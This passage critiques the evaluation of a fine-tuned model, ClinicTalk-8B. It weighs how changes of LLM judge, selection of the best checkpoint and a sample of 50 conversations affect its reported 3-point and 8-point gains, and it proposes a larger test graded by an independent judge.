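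ClinicTalk-8B's 3-point lead over the larger model is the easiest result to dismiss, because the change of judge alone could account for it. In *RubricAtlas* (2026), a second judge regraded 989 research reports and scored them 8 points lower on average than the first. The two judges still ranked the agents similarly. Of 36 pairs of agents that the first judge had placed more than a point apart, only one changed order. That agreement doesn't support ClinicTalk-8B's lead, because the new judge didn't grade the larger model.

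The 8-point gain over the base model is more believable, but imprecise. If the gain has a standard deviation of 30 points across conversations, the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 16.5 points. The interval also doesn't account for any inflation from choosing the best checkpoint.

The results support saying that one selected checkpoint scored 8 points above its base model on 50 conversations, with a margin of error of 8.5 points, according to a judge from the same company as the training judge. Testing the same checkpoint on 1,000 other conversations would reduce the margin of error to about 2 points and remove the bias from selecting the checkpoint. GPT-4.1 and a judge from another company could then grade the same answers.
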